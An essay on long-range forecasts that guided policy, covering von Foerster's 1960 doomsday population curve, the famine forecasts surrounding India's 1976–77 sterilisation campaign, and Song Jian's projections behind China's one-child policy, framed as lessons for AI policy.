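# Policies Built on Long-Range Forecasts That Proved Wrong, and Their Lessons for AI Policy

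## What does it mean for a policy to rest on a long-range forecast?

A long-range forecast is a claim about what will happen ten or more years ahead, made firmly enough to guide a decision. Governments rely on these forecasts for choices that take decades to show results or to undo, such as how many power stations to order, how much oil to count on, and whether to press citizens to have fewer children. Some of these forecasts proved badly wrong, and some of the policies built on them hurt millions of people. Other forecasts gave correct warnings, but governments waited too long to act. Policy on artificial intelligence (AI) now faces the same problem, since some AI forecasts have been overestimates and others underestimates.

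Forecasting is both impossible and indispensable. Writing about half-century population figures in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz observed that all statistics describe the past, while action matters only for the future, and that the past and future have no necessary connection.

### The population that was due to become infinite

A famous long-range forecast came due on Friday 13 November 2026. In the journal *Science*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had put the human population at infinity on that day. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois with an interest in self-regulating systems. He and his two co-authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted one curve to them:

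$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the date. The best fit gave $K = 1.79 \times 10^{11}$, $k = 0.99$ and $t_0 = 2026.87 \pm 5.5$ years. As $t$ approaches $t_0$, the denominator approaches zero and $N$ grows without limit. The exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

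The curve came from a serious idea. In the usual models of animal populations, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his co-authors supposed that humans differ because they communicate and form coalitions against nature, so that more people could mean faster growth per head. A few lines of algebra show why this completely changes the long run.

In ordinary exponential growth, each person adds the same amount on average, so $dN/dt = N/T$ for some constant $T$. The population then doubles at fixed intervals. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many doublings, and therefore infinite time.

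Now let growth per head rise in proportion to the population. Rounding $k$ to 1, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N^2}{C}, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{N}\right) = -\frac{1}{C}.$$

The right-hand side of the second version is constant, so $1/N$ falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date, when $N$ becomes infinite. Under exponential growth, $1/N$ keeps halving but never reaches zero. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recommends plotting $1/N$ because hyperbolic growth is then easy to recognize as a straight line.

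On the 1960 curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before November 13, 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016, and six months by the end of 2025. Infinitely many doublings fit before that date, much as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one.

The actual population is about 8.3 billion, according to the United Nations figure cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The formula reaches that number in 2004 and gives more than 200 billion for the start of 2026.

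The formula did well for a surprisingly long time, though. For 1975 it gives about 3.6 billion people, and the actual population was 4 billion, so the world was ahead of the forecast. It was still ahead in 1994, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. But the link between population size and growth rate, on which the formula depended, had weakened in the mid-1960s, a few years after publication, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Anyone who checked the formula against headcounts in 1985 would still have found a respectable fit, about twenty years after the reason for it had gone. Population totals change slowly because most of the people alive in one decade are still alive in the next, so they are a poor place to look for early signs that a forecast is failing.

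Von Foerster and his co-authors took comfort from having to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last data point. That figure counts calendar years, but population would have to double without limit to get from 3 billion to infinity. Their stated margin of error, 5.5 years, was no help either, because it measures how well the data pin down the date *if the curve continues* and makes no allowance for the curve being wrong. Later data moved the date well outside that margin. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated 2052, give or take ten years, a range that does not overlap with the original. Yakovenko's refit gives 2030, but with a bend after 2000 that replaces the infinity with a peak.

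### Forecast, projection, scenario, warning

Von Foerster and his co-authors published a projection rather than a forecast, meaning they calculated what follows if stated assumptions hold. Under the title they printed the condition that the date holds only if the population keeps growing as it had over the previous two thousand years. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in the *Introduction* to a volume on population forecasting, point out that a projection in this sense is correct by definition unless someone makes an arithmetic error. It becomes a forecast only when somebody asserts that the assumptions will hold.

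Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, take the conditional reading of the forecast seriously. Population cannot become infinite, so on this reading the forecast implied that a pattern of growth many centuries old was about to end. That pattern did begin to end within a few years, which would make the widely ridiculed forecast right.

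TIME magazine's 1960 report listed the conditions, among them no nuclear war, a cooperative world society and unlimited food, but it also told readers that von Foerster's doomsday was the year 2026. Such conditions tend to get lost as a number passes from a journal to a newspaper to a minister. "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", a 1962 piece in *Science* by von Foerster and his co-authors, returned to the problem. Umpleby lists it in *Papers on World Population* among the exchanges that followed.

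Publishers share the blame with readers when a projection is taken as a forecast. Ahlburg and Lutz regard the distinction between projections and forecasts as false in practice. A demographer could calculate any number of projections but publishes one, or a few with a preferred middle line, presumably because that one looks most likely. Their argument seems right, at least for official figures. A projection therefore counts as a forecast once its publisher or user treats its assumptions as true.

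A scenario is one of several projections presented together, with no claim about which will happen. Scenarios guard against false confidence in a single number, but readers can misuse them by picking the one whose result they prefer. Keyfitz remarked that such a reader might as well choose among random numbers.

A warning combines a forecast of harm with a call to prevent it, so whoever issues it hopes the forecast will fail. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the 1960 paper with von Foerster, remembers it as a tongue-in-cheek warning. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says the aim was to get humanity to limit population growth before finite resources did. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's archive but, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), still cannot fully settle whether von Foerster meant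 a dire warning, a satire or a mathematical trick.

### From a measured trend to a remedy

A policy that rests on a forecast depends on four steps: measuring a trend, projecting it forward, predicting how the projected future will affect people, and choosing a remedy. Any one of these steps can be wrong even if the other three are right.

The population figures that forecasts start from are less reliable than they look. Between 1951 and 1996 the United Nations changed its estimate of the world's population *in 1950* seventeen times, according to *The Accuracy of Past Projections*, a review of old UN and World Bank figures. Nigeria's 1991 census led demographers to cut their estimates of the country's population by almost 30 percent. Earlier projections for Nigeria had started from too high a number, so they would have been wrong even if they had predicted birth rates correctly. The U.S. Census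 Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a world total of 8.2 billion for July, but cautions that some of the underlying data are several years old and that the Bureau has projected them forward.

A projection can go wrong even when the measurements behind it are tolerable, and the doomsday curve is a clear example. In 1958, UN demographers with much the same knowledge of the present as von Foerster projected 6.28 billion people for the year 2000, which was 3.6 percent above the 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion. The doomsday formula gives about 7 billion for the same year. In Gibbs's report, Cohen attributes the error to von Foerster's leaving out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children.

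A forecast can be right about a trend and wrong about its consequences, or the reverse. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued against the followers of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who expected population to outrun food. They wrote that for a hundred generations humans had found the technology to feed themselves and would keep doing so, and that their descendants would not starve but "be squeezed to death". Their population numbers were badly wrong, but, as DeGeurin notes, they were right that the world would mostly be fed. Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) made roughly the opposite error. The population grew rapidly, as the book predicted, but the global famine it also predicted did not happen.

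The remaining step is to choose a remedy, and a population curve cannot determine that choice. The 1960 paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a kind of population thermostat, that would cut the birth rate to about half its level and bring the average family to just over two children. It mentioned ideas then in circulation, such as legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, without choosing among them. MacEachern asks whether the proposal meant birth control or coercion, and the paper does not make this clear. A pregnant reader in Nova Scotia, already the mother of two teenagers, wrote to von Foerster that overpopulation would soon take care of itself if women could have only the children they wanted. Her remedy and a compulsory one start from the same trend, projection and feared consequence, but they are very different morally.

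The world has nearly met the target. Shendruk puts the global birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports UN figures that put the worldwide total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, at 2.3. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population steady in the long run. Whether anyone's arithmetic was sound is a separate question from how much of the fall governments forced and how much people chose.

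The chain matters because people tend to carry their confidence in one link over to the next. A close fit to two thousand years of data makes the remedy at the end of the chain seem scientific, although the data bear only on the first link and perhaps the second. Suppose that each link has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is $0.8^4$, or about 41 percent, so a policy-maker could be fairly sure of each link and still probably be wrong about the whole chain.

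### Why the outcome alone settles little

A self-defeating forecast fails because people acted on it and prevented the outcome. It is easy to mistake for a false alarm, which is a warning that led to action although the danger was absent or much smaller than stated, because in both cases a warning is followed by a policy and no disaster occurs.

They differ on what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe that, but it is possible to find evidence about it. If births began to fall before a programme started, or fell just as fast in neighbouring countries that had none, the programme probably did less than its defenders believe. The Nova Scotia letter is a small piece of such evidence. It suggests that some people already wanted smaller families in 1960, without being alarmed about the year 2026, but lacked safe contraception. One letter from Canada cannot show how strong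 that demand was elsewhere.

The opposite failure is the missed warning, a correct warning that people acted on late or not at all. Keyfitz gives two undramatic examples. Forecasters correctly predicted that school attendance would fall and that the number of pensioners would rise, but the people who needed these forecasts disregarded them.

Luck also affects how a policy looks in hindsight. Imagine a town with a one-in-ten chance of a flood that would do $20 billion of damage, and an embankment that would prevent it for $1 billion. The expected loss without the embankment is $2 billion, so the town should build it. Nine times out of ten the flood never comes, and a later critic can call the money wasted. A neighbouring town that faces the same odds and builds nothing will probably look shrewd. Neither verdict is fair, because a decision should be judged on what its makers knew, or could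 have found out, at the time. The harm a policy did should be judged separately, against what would have happened without it. A government can do well on one test and badly on the other, and a bad forecast does not excuse a cruel remedy when gentler ones were available.

### Which cases count

A historical episode counts as evidence here only if it contains a dated forecast, a decision that cited it, and a known outcome. The forecast needs a date because an undated one could always still come true, and the decision must cite it because the link between them would otherwise be guesswork. Even a citation doesn't prove that the forecast drove the decision, since a minister who has already decided for other reasons can find a forecast to quote, so we also need to ask in each case whether the government would have done the same thing anyway. When a government is accused of waiting too long, the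 decision to examine is the decision to wait, and the evidence needed is that officials had received the warning.

The doomsday paper fails this test. It gave a date and the outcome is known, but MacEachern describes no response from a government ministry, only from newspapers, magazines and a run of *Pogo* comic strips.

The test also skews the sample. It excludes wrong forecasts that everyone ignored, because they led to no decision, and few historians study sound forecasts that led to successful projects, such as a reservoir. The remaining cases can show how a forecast leads to harm, but not how often. Most long-range forecasts about AI cannot pass the test yet because their dates have not arrived.

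## How did famine forecasts shape population policy in India?

In the late 1960s several American authors forecast that India would soon be unable to feed its people. Between April 1976 and March 1977, Indian government doctors sterilised about 8.3 million people, many of them under threat. India had already been running a population programme for more than fifteen years when the most famous of the forecasts appeared, so the forecasts may not have caused the sterilisations.

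### The forecasts and their remedies

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, expected that from 1975 the United States would no longer have enough surplus grain for every hungry country. They proposed sharing it out by triage, as army doctors do when they have more wounded than they can treat. According to The PorPor Books Blog, the Paddocks classed Libya and the Gambia as "walking wounded" who could manage alone, while Pakistan and Tunisia would receive food because it might save them. India, Egypt and Haiti "can't be saved" and would get none. The Paddocks knew about the high-yield wheat that the plant breeder Norman Borlaug was developing, but thought it would not be enough. A 1968 review in the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* complained that they took the world economy for granted, although 95 percent of its agricultural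 research money went to the non-tropical soils of rich countries.

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known for his work on butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did now. Later in the book he was less certain. If the optimists were right, he wrote, the present misery would last perhaps two more decades, and if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". But he turned this conditional projection into a forecast by adding that most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and that "we should plan on the assumption that they are correct".

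An Indian diplomat had hoped that India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. Ehrlich replied that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who expected this by 1971, "if ever". He also quoted with approval Raymond Ewell, a self-described old India hand, who expected India to have 200 million more people by 1980. Ewell could not see how the country would feed them by then, though he thought it might manage by 1990 or 2000.

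Ehrlich wanted population control in the United States through incentives and penalties, "but by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and he wanted the US government to push other countries into their own programmes. He saw no rational alternative to some form of the Paddocks' triage. His version would have concentrated aid on selected regions, with population control as the basic condition. It would also have used village television sets to tell people, if necessary, that their food supplies depended on their cooperation.

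### A programme older than the book

Gyan Prakash's *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, which draws on archival work by Matthew Connelly, traces India's population programme back to the 1930s. Indian economists were already arguing then that high birth rates kept the country poor, and some of the upper-caste elite feared that the poor would outbreed them. In 1940 the Congress party's planning committee warned of the "gradual predominance of inferior social strata". Independent India's first five-year plan, which began in 1951, included population control.

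Foreign money and advice came soon after. In 1955 Douglas Ensminger, head of the Delhi office of the Ford Foundation, an American charity, won over a reluctant health minister and arranged for two American experts to help her write a policy. The government set up a family planning board the next year. Its budget rose from about 50 million rupees in the second five-year plan to 270 million in the third, and by 1962 doctors were performing 172,000 sterilisations a year.

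President Lyndon Johnson could put more pressure on India than any author could, because after two bad harvests the country depended on American grain. In 1966, according to Ehrlich, the United States shipped India nine million tons of wheat, a quarter of the American crop. Indira Gandhi, the new prime minister, visited Washington that year. No record of her conversations with Johnson exists, but he reported that her government agreed that food and population were linked. Soon after her return, she accepted a committee's proposals to reverse a decline in the use of intrauterine devices (IUDs). Prakash concludes that the Americans used aid as leverage, which seems right, although Gandhi probably needed little persuading. As a junior member of the previous cabinet, she had already pressed for paying women to accept IUDs.

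Indira Gandhi's government adopted payments for IUD insertions and sterilisations as national policy in 1966, as the Ford Foundation, the World Bank and others had been recommending. Each state received 11 rupees for an IUD insertion, 30 for a vasectomy and 40 for a tubectomy (female sterilisation), to divide among patients, staff and recruiters. That year famine struck the state of Bihar, which until then had met only 12 percent of its IUD target. About 100,000 people there came forward in 1966–67 and 200,000 the following year, most of them choosing sterilisation because it paid more. Hunger therefore shaped population policy in India in a way that none of the forecasters had described, by driving people to accept sterilisation for money.

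Indian officials were also discussing coercion before Ehrlich's book came out. Sripati Chandrasekhar, a demographer who became health minister in 1967, wanted to make sterilisation compulsory for every man with more than three children, but the cabinet refused. Ehrlich endorsed the proposal the following year, writing that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead with it.

*The Population Bomb* appeared in May 1968, but no major newspaper reviewed it for four months, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. It became a best-seller only after Ehrlich charmed the audience of a late-night television show in February 1970. Ensminger left Delhi that same year, after promoting population programmes for nineteen years. He is therefore a poor example of the policymakers and philanthropists who, according to the Breakthrough Institute's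 *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* (2026), jumped on board after the book's success.

### The Emergency

On 25 June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, shortly after a court convicted her of electoral malpractice. Her government jailed opponents, censored the press and suspended civil liberties. The mass sterilisation drive began ten months later, with the National Population Policy of April 1976. Its chief promoter was Gandhi's son Sanjay, who held no government office but toured the districts pressuring officials.

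The policy raised the payments, tied central aid to each state's family planning results and allowed states to make sterilisation compulsory. Maharashtra's government passed a bill making it compulsory for couples with three or more children. Sur's *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India* draws on records of the time to describe the quotas and penalties that officials used elsewhere. Uttar Pradesh withheld the June 1976 salaries of more than 24,000 health employees who had missed their quotas. Some places required a sterilisation certificate for housing, irrigation water, a ration card or public health care. One night in November, police surrounded the village of Uttawar in Haryana, ordered all males over 15 out onto the road and took away about 400 of them. Many faced charges of possessing illegal weapons or threatening violence, and went from the police stations to sterilisation clinics.

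After the Emergency, an official inquiry called the Shah Commission recorded that doctors had sterilised 548 unmarried men and that nearly 2,000 men had died from botched operations, according to *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026).

Published totals for the campaign differ, mostly because they count different things:

- The figure of 8.3 million covers all operations in the Indian financial year from April 1976 to March 1977.
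- About 6.2 million of these were vasectomies, which is probably where the Breakthrough Institute gets "over 6 million" sterilisations for 1976.
- Smithsonian Magazine puts "more than eight million" in 1975 alone, but that is the 1976–77 total assigned to the wrong year.
- The 1976–77 total was more than three times that of the year before, so the two financial years together come to roughly 11 million. That sum includes operations from the weeks before the Emergency began.

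These figures include more than forced sterilisations. Some people would have chosen the operation anyway, and others agreed because they needed the money or feared for their jobs. Doctors sterilised about 5.5 million more people in 1976–77 than in the previous year, which gives a rough idea of what the drive added. Officials under pressure to meet targets also had a reason to inflate their returns, although Singh and Vincent think they did so only to a limited extent.

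### What the forecasts added

The best documentary evidence linking a forecast to Indian policy is a 1970 Ford Foundation report. Ford's staff told the government to expect the population of 540 million to grow by 130 million over the coming decade, and warned that the increase would crush the economy. They considered compulsory sterilisation, along with tax and property rules, and argued that measures which seemed "harsh or punitive" might be justified. The government then moved in the direction the report suggested. From 1971 it organised large vasectomy camps with district targets, and by Prakash's figures male sterilisations rose from 1.3 million in 1970–71 to 3.1 million in 1972–73. However, the report was mainly about poverty and economic planning, not mass famine.

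Historians disagree about how voluntary those camps were. Singh and Vincent call the vasectomy programme behind the 1973 peak voluntary. Prakash follows Marika Vicziany, who argued that it was already coercive to pay destitute people for vasectomies during a drought and to send the district magistrate to their village with the mobile clinic. If Vicziany is right, the Emergency expanded a programme that was already coercive.

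The forecasts cannot explain why the number of sterilisations then tripled in one year, or why it rose so unevenly, since everyone in India faced the same predictions. Sur cites a 1979 finding by Davidson Gwatkin that a state's distance from Delhi could account for two-thirds of the differences between states in extra sterilisations, although distance had been irrelevant before the drive. Distance mattered during the drive because Sanjay Gandhi's influence was greatest in the states around the capital. Who held power and who could object had changed in 1976, since the courts, newspapers and opposition parties that might have stopped the Uttawar raid no longer could.

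Without the famine forecasts, India would probably still have had a large population programme with targets and payments, and Sanjay Gandhi might well have taken it over. The forecasts probably made foreign donors more generous and less inclined to ask questions. The World Bank provided $66 million for India's programmes between 1972 and 1980. Its president, Robert McNamara, welcomed the drive, saying, "At long last, India is moving to effectively address its population problem." He would probably not have said that about mass vasectomies unless he believed that something much worse was coming. Still, this is an inference about the climate of opinion, and Prakash's account includes no Indian decision that cites Ehrlich or the Paddocks.

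### The population arrived and so did the food

The population forecasts were good. Ford's staff expected India to add 130 million people in the 1970s, and the census showed an increase of 135 million, from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981. Ewell's forecast of 200 million more people in thirteen years was somewhat high, since growth at the census rate would have added about 175 million. The United Nations' 1958 projection of world population was similarly close.

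The forecasters went wrong when they moved from predicting the number of people to predicting what would happen to them. In the Green Revolution, farmers used new seeds, fertiliser and irrigation to grow three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land, according to the Breakthrough Institute. These gains also depended on the government, which guaranteed minimum prices, subsidised fertiliser, extended credit and bought grain for public stores. India went from depending on imports in the early 1960s to near self-sufficiency in staple grains within about a decade.

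Falling fertility explains little of this, at least in the 1970s, because the population grew about as fast as the pessimists had expected. Smaller families made a difference later. As child mortality fell and opportunities widened, parents chose to have fewer children, and India's total fertility rate is now around 2.1.

The famine forecast probably did not defeat itself by prompting India to act. Some Indian officials did act on fears of food shortage. Ehrlich mentions that in 1959 the Indian government predicted a serious gap between food and population by 1965–66, and the gap appeared, partly because of bad monsoons. But the state had been expanding its agricultural research since the 1950s, and that work was well under way before either American book came out. The Paddocks had considered the new wheat and dismissed it, and their proposal to stop sending grain to India would have made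 a famine more likely. The forecast of unavoidable mass starvation was a false alarm, even though India's food shortage in the mid-1960s was real.

Ehrlich's warnings about the environment were more accurate. He said that a drive for higher yields would lead to heavy use of chemicals and damage the land. The Breakthrough Institute, which is otherwise scathing about him, accepts that intensive use of fertiliser and groundwater has caused long-term environmental stress.

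### What the campaign left behind

Indira Gandhi called an election in January 1977 and lost it in March. Sterilisation was among voters' grievances, and a popular slogan punned on voting her out and saving one's manhood. But voters had also lived through censorship and mass arrests, so it is impossible to tell from the result how many turned against her because of sterilisation. The new government did not resume the sterilisation drive. The Department of Family Planning became the Department of Family Welfare, and over the following years the programme shifted its focus from men to women.

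The damage to public trust may have lasted much longer. Sur compared how far each Indian state's sterilisations in 1976–77 exceeded the previous year's with the vaccination records of children under five in a 2015–16 national survey. After controlling for family, local and state characteristics, Sur found that the vaccination index was about 3 percentage points lower in a state with the average excess than in a state with none. Since officials might have pushed hardest in places that already distrusted doctors, Sur also used each state capital's distance from Delhi to isolate the variation due to Sanjay Gandhi's influence. With this method, the estimated reduction was 8.1 points, and the sample average was 32.1 percent. Mothers in heavily exposed states were also more likely to give birth at home and to cite distrust of health facilities or poor service as a reason.

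The larger number calls for caution because India has only a few dozen states, and those near Delhi differ from those in the far south in many ways that affect health. Sur showed that distance did not predict sterilisations in 1975–76, which supports the story about Sanjay Gandhi but does not rule out that geography affected vaccination in some other way. The negative association itself seems fairly solid, and rumours that vaccines cause sterility were still a problem for an Indian vaccination campaign in 2017.

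Singh and Vincent used smaller units, following 199 districts from 1972 to 2013. They divided the districts into two groups by how sharply the share of sterilised couples had risen in 1976–77, then compared how crime changed in each. In the high-coercion group, where the share had risen more sharply, murders increased by about 8 per million people more than in the other group, and reported rapes by about 7 per million more. Those differences equal 17 and 33 percent of the average rates over the whole period. The rates in the two groups had not clearly diverged beforehand, but there are only four earlier years to check. The rape figures may also partly reflect a greater willingness to report, so the murder result is stronger because murder is harder to hide. Most people arrested for these crimes in later decades were too young to have been sterilised in 1976. Singh and Vincent therefore suspect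 that humiliation and harsher attitudes to women passed from one generation to the next, though they cannot show this directly with their data.

The most damaging finding for the policy is that household surveys show no evidence that the coercive campaign reduced fertility. This comes from comparing more and less coerced districts, so it could miss an effect that was the same everywhere, but the campaign's defenders would have expected a clear drop in the hardest-hit districts. One likely reason there was no such drop is that the men who had vasectomies were about 35 on average, and many would already have had most of their children.

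### Ehrlich's defence and the Simon wager

Ehrlich complained that people kept quoting his scenarios as predictions. His book did contain three imagined futures, and in a passage quoted in Paleo-Future's *The Population Bomb* (2007), he warned that none would come true "as stated", although they described the kinds of disaster that would occur. His complaint is fair for the scenarios, but not for the claim that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, which he stated outright in the prologue. In 1970 he also told CBS News that "the end" would come within fifteen years.

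Ehrlich also pointed out that famines struck India, Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa in the 1970s. The economist Stephen Devereux, cited in Smithsonian Magazine, counted four to five million deaths from starvation in the decade, most of them due to war. Even if "hundreds of millions" means only two hundred million, the forecast was at least forty times too high. The share of the world's people who go hungry has since fallen from about one in four to one in ten, while the population has more than doubled. Ehrlich called this a temporary reprieve. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and his wife Anne, who had co-written the original book without credit, suggested that the original book's basic message had become even more important.

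Ehrlich did not regard himself as responsible for the abuses, and he never called for police raids or botched surgery. But he had called for compulsion. In the book's last chapter, "What If I'm Wrong?", he argued that little would be lost if he was, because people would still end up better fed and happier. That is a reasonable argument for planting more wheat, but not for sterilization, which was then irreversible in practice.

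Ehrlich's best-known public defeat was a bet on metal prices. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, bet Ehrlich and two colleagues $1,000 on the prices of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ehrlich's side chose the metals. If the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, they would. It cost less, and Ehrlich sent a cheque for $576.07. The outcome depended a good deal on the starting date, because metals were expensive in 1980 after a decade of inflation and oil shocks. Ehrlich would have won the same bet from 2000 to 2010, when Chinese industry was buying heavily. A ten-year bet on five metals is weak evidence about either man's larger theory, and it did not test whether India could grow enough wheat.

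After Ehrlich died in March 2026, the Breakthrough Institute objected to the *New York Times* obituary, which had called his findings "premature" and described his critics as "conservatives and academic rivals". The second phrase is too narrow. Betsy Hartmann, whose 1987 book *Reproductive Rights and Wrongs* exposed coercive programmes, attacked population control for what it did to the people subjected to it. Sunita Narain, who heads an environmental think tank in Delhi, attributes the crowds that alarmed Ehrlich there in 1966 to government plans that drew migrants into the city. "Premature" is odder, because it suggests that the famine is still coming, when India was becoming self-sufficient in food during the decade for which Ehrlich had predicted it.

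## How did a computer projection help bring about China's one-child policy?

Between 1978 and 1980 Song Jian, a missile scientist, used computer projections to argue that China needed drastic birth control. He projected that at three births per woman, the country would have more than 4 billion people by 2080. Song briefed the leadership himself, so forecast and policy were much more closely linked than in India. In September 1980 the Communist Party asked couples to stop at one child. Historians still disagree about whether Song changed the leaders' minds or gave them a scientific reason for a policy they already wanted.

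### From missiles to births

Song trained in the Soviet Union and specialised in cybernetics, the study of how to control machines and other systems. He worked at a missile laboratory with the backing of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. According to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), Song moved into population studies partly because the Cultural Revolution had ruined other fields. Mao's government had nearly destroyed sociology and demography, so few demographers were in a position to contradict him. Most defence scientists had kept working, and Song had access to computers.

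The idea of modelling population this way came from abroad. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for an international group called the Club of Rome, used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to argue that continued growth would end in collapse. According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, Song also met a Dutch mathematician named Olsder, who later recalled discussing population planning with him over beers and attaching no importance to it. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that Song altered the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily" and persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only way out.

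His central equation was sound and fairly simple. Wang, Dessalles and Chou (2022), in *Modelling the impact of birth control policies on China's population and age*, identify it as the McKendrick equation, also known as the von Foerster equation after the physicist behind the doomsday curve. If $f(t,a)$ is the number of women of age $a$ at time $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = -\mu(a)\,f(t,a), \qquad f(t,0) = \eta \int_0^\infty \beta(a)\,f(t,a)\,da.$$

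The first part means that everyone grows a year older each year and some people die, at a rate $\mu(a)$ that depends on age. The second part adds up the baby girls, where $\beta(a)$ is the birth rate among women of age $a$ and $\eta$ is the share of babies who are girls. An engineer would naturally treat $\beta$ as the control, the quantity to adjust until the system reaches its target. But the equation doesn't predict what $\beta$ will be if the government leaves it alone, so the modeller has to supply that.

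### What three births per woman does in a century

In his most alarming scenario, Song assumed the total fertility rate would stay at 3.0 for a hundred years. This gave a projected population of 4.3 billion by 2080, according to *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018).

A rough calculation by generations shows where such a number comes from. At 3.0 births per woman, against a replacement rate of 2.1, each generation is 3.0/2.1, or 1.43, times as large as the last. At 2.3 births it is only 1.10 times as large. A generation lasts about 27 years, and the people alive in 2080 would have been born over the preceding decades, so roughly three rounds of childbearing separate them from the population of 1980:

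$$\left(\frac{3.0}{2.1}\right)^3 \approx 2.9, \qquad \left(\frac{2.3}{2.1}\right)^3 \approx 1.3.$$

China had about 980 million people in 1980, so these factors give 2.9 billion and 1.3 billion. Song's total of 4.3 billion is higher than the first figure because China's population was very young. Many girls already born would soon become mothers, which makes a population grow for decades even at replacement fertility, an effect demographers call momentum. Momentum has to add about half to 2.9 billion to reach 4.3 billion. Adding half to 1.3 billion as well gives about 1.9 billion. A difference of 0.7 births per woman, held for a century, therefore accounts for more than 2 billion people.

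Chinese fertility had fallen fast by the time Song made this calculation, from almost six births per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) puts it at 2.24 in 1980, although it rose again afterwards. Song's 3.0 came from a 1975 survey, and better data later showed that the true rate that year was about 3.6. Song and a co-author dismissed the discrepancy in a footnote in a 1985 book, saying it had "no effect for population projection". By the rough calculation above, a rate of 3.6 would have given more than 7 billion people.

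In Song's defence, he ran several scenarios with different birth rates, and a constant rate is a common starting point. Coercion had also caused much of the fall in fertility during the 1970s, so he could not assume fertility would stay low if coercion eased. But politicians treated his projection of 4.3 billion as a forecast, and used it as scientific proof of what would happen without drastic measures.

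Song's choice of target mattered as much as his choice of fertility rate. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that his group set China's ideal population for about 2080 at 700 million or less, although Wang, Dessalles and Chou give a range of roughly 700 million to 1 billion. The country already had almost a billion people. By the same rough calculation, 2.1 births per woman would have left about 1.5 billion people in 2080. Families averaging about two children could have achieved that, so two children became too many only because the target required the population to shrink.

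### Had the leaders already decided?

Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* gives Song a decisive role. Marketplace (2010) summarises the book as saying that he "wowed" key population meetings with his computer projections. Her publisher, University of California Press, goes further in its description of the book, claiming that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policy.

China had been limiting births by force for most of a decade before the one-child policy. From the early 1970s, under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", officials enforced late marriage, required at least four years between births, and allowed two children in cities and three in the countryside. Whyte and his co-authors describe local birth planning workers who tracked women's menstrual cycles to catch unauthorised pregnancies. Officials threatened to deny extra babies the household registration that gave access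 to rations and schooling. IUD insertions rose from 6.2 million in 1971 to 14 million in 1973. Female sterilisations doubled between 1978 and 1979, to 5.3 million, before the government announced the policy nationally.

The leadership was considering a one-child limit by 1978, and Chen Muhua, the official in charge of tightening the birth programme, pushed hard for it. Song solved his equations in 1979. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* records that several provinces began restricting couples to one child late that year. The national announcement followed on 25 September 1980. Wikipedia's *One-child policy* lists scholars who reject the hijacking story, including Liang Zhongtang, an internal critic of the policy who attended discussions about it in Chengdu. They hold that the idea came from Party leaders, who wanted income per head to rise quickly. According to Golley, in *Population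 and the Economy*, Deng Xiaoping set a population target of 1.2 billion for 2000 in February 1980, to support his goal of quadrupling income per head.

The dates support the sceptics on where the idea came from. Greenhalgh's narrower claim, that Song's science broke a political deadlock, is easier to accept, since a deadlock implies that some leaders already wanted a strong policy and others were holding back. China would probably have tightened its birth limits without Song, but it is much less clear that the government would have limited nearly everyone to one child, because there was also a two-child proposal, which his projections made look hopelessly weak.

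### Two children, spaced apart

In 1979 Liang proposed allowing every couple two children, with late marriage and a long gap between births. This was close to the existing programme. In 1985 John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that his plan could have kept China's population under the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000. Under the one-child policy, the population that year was 1.27 billion.

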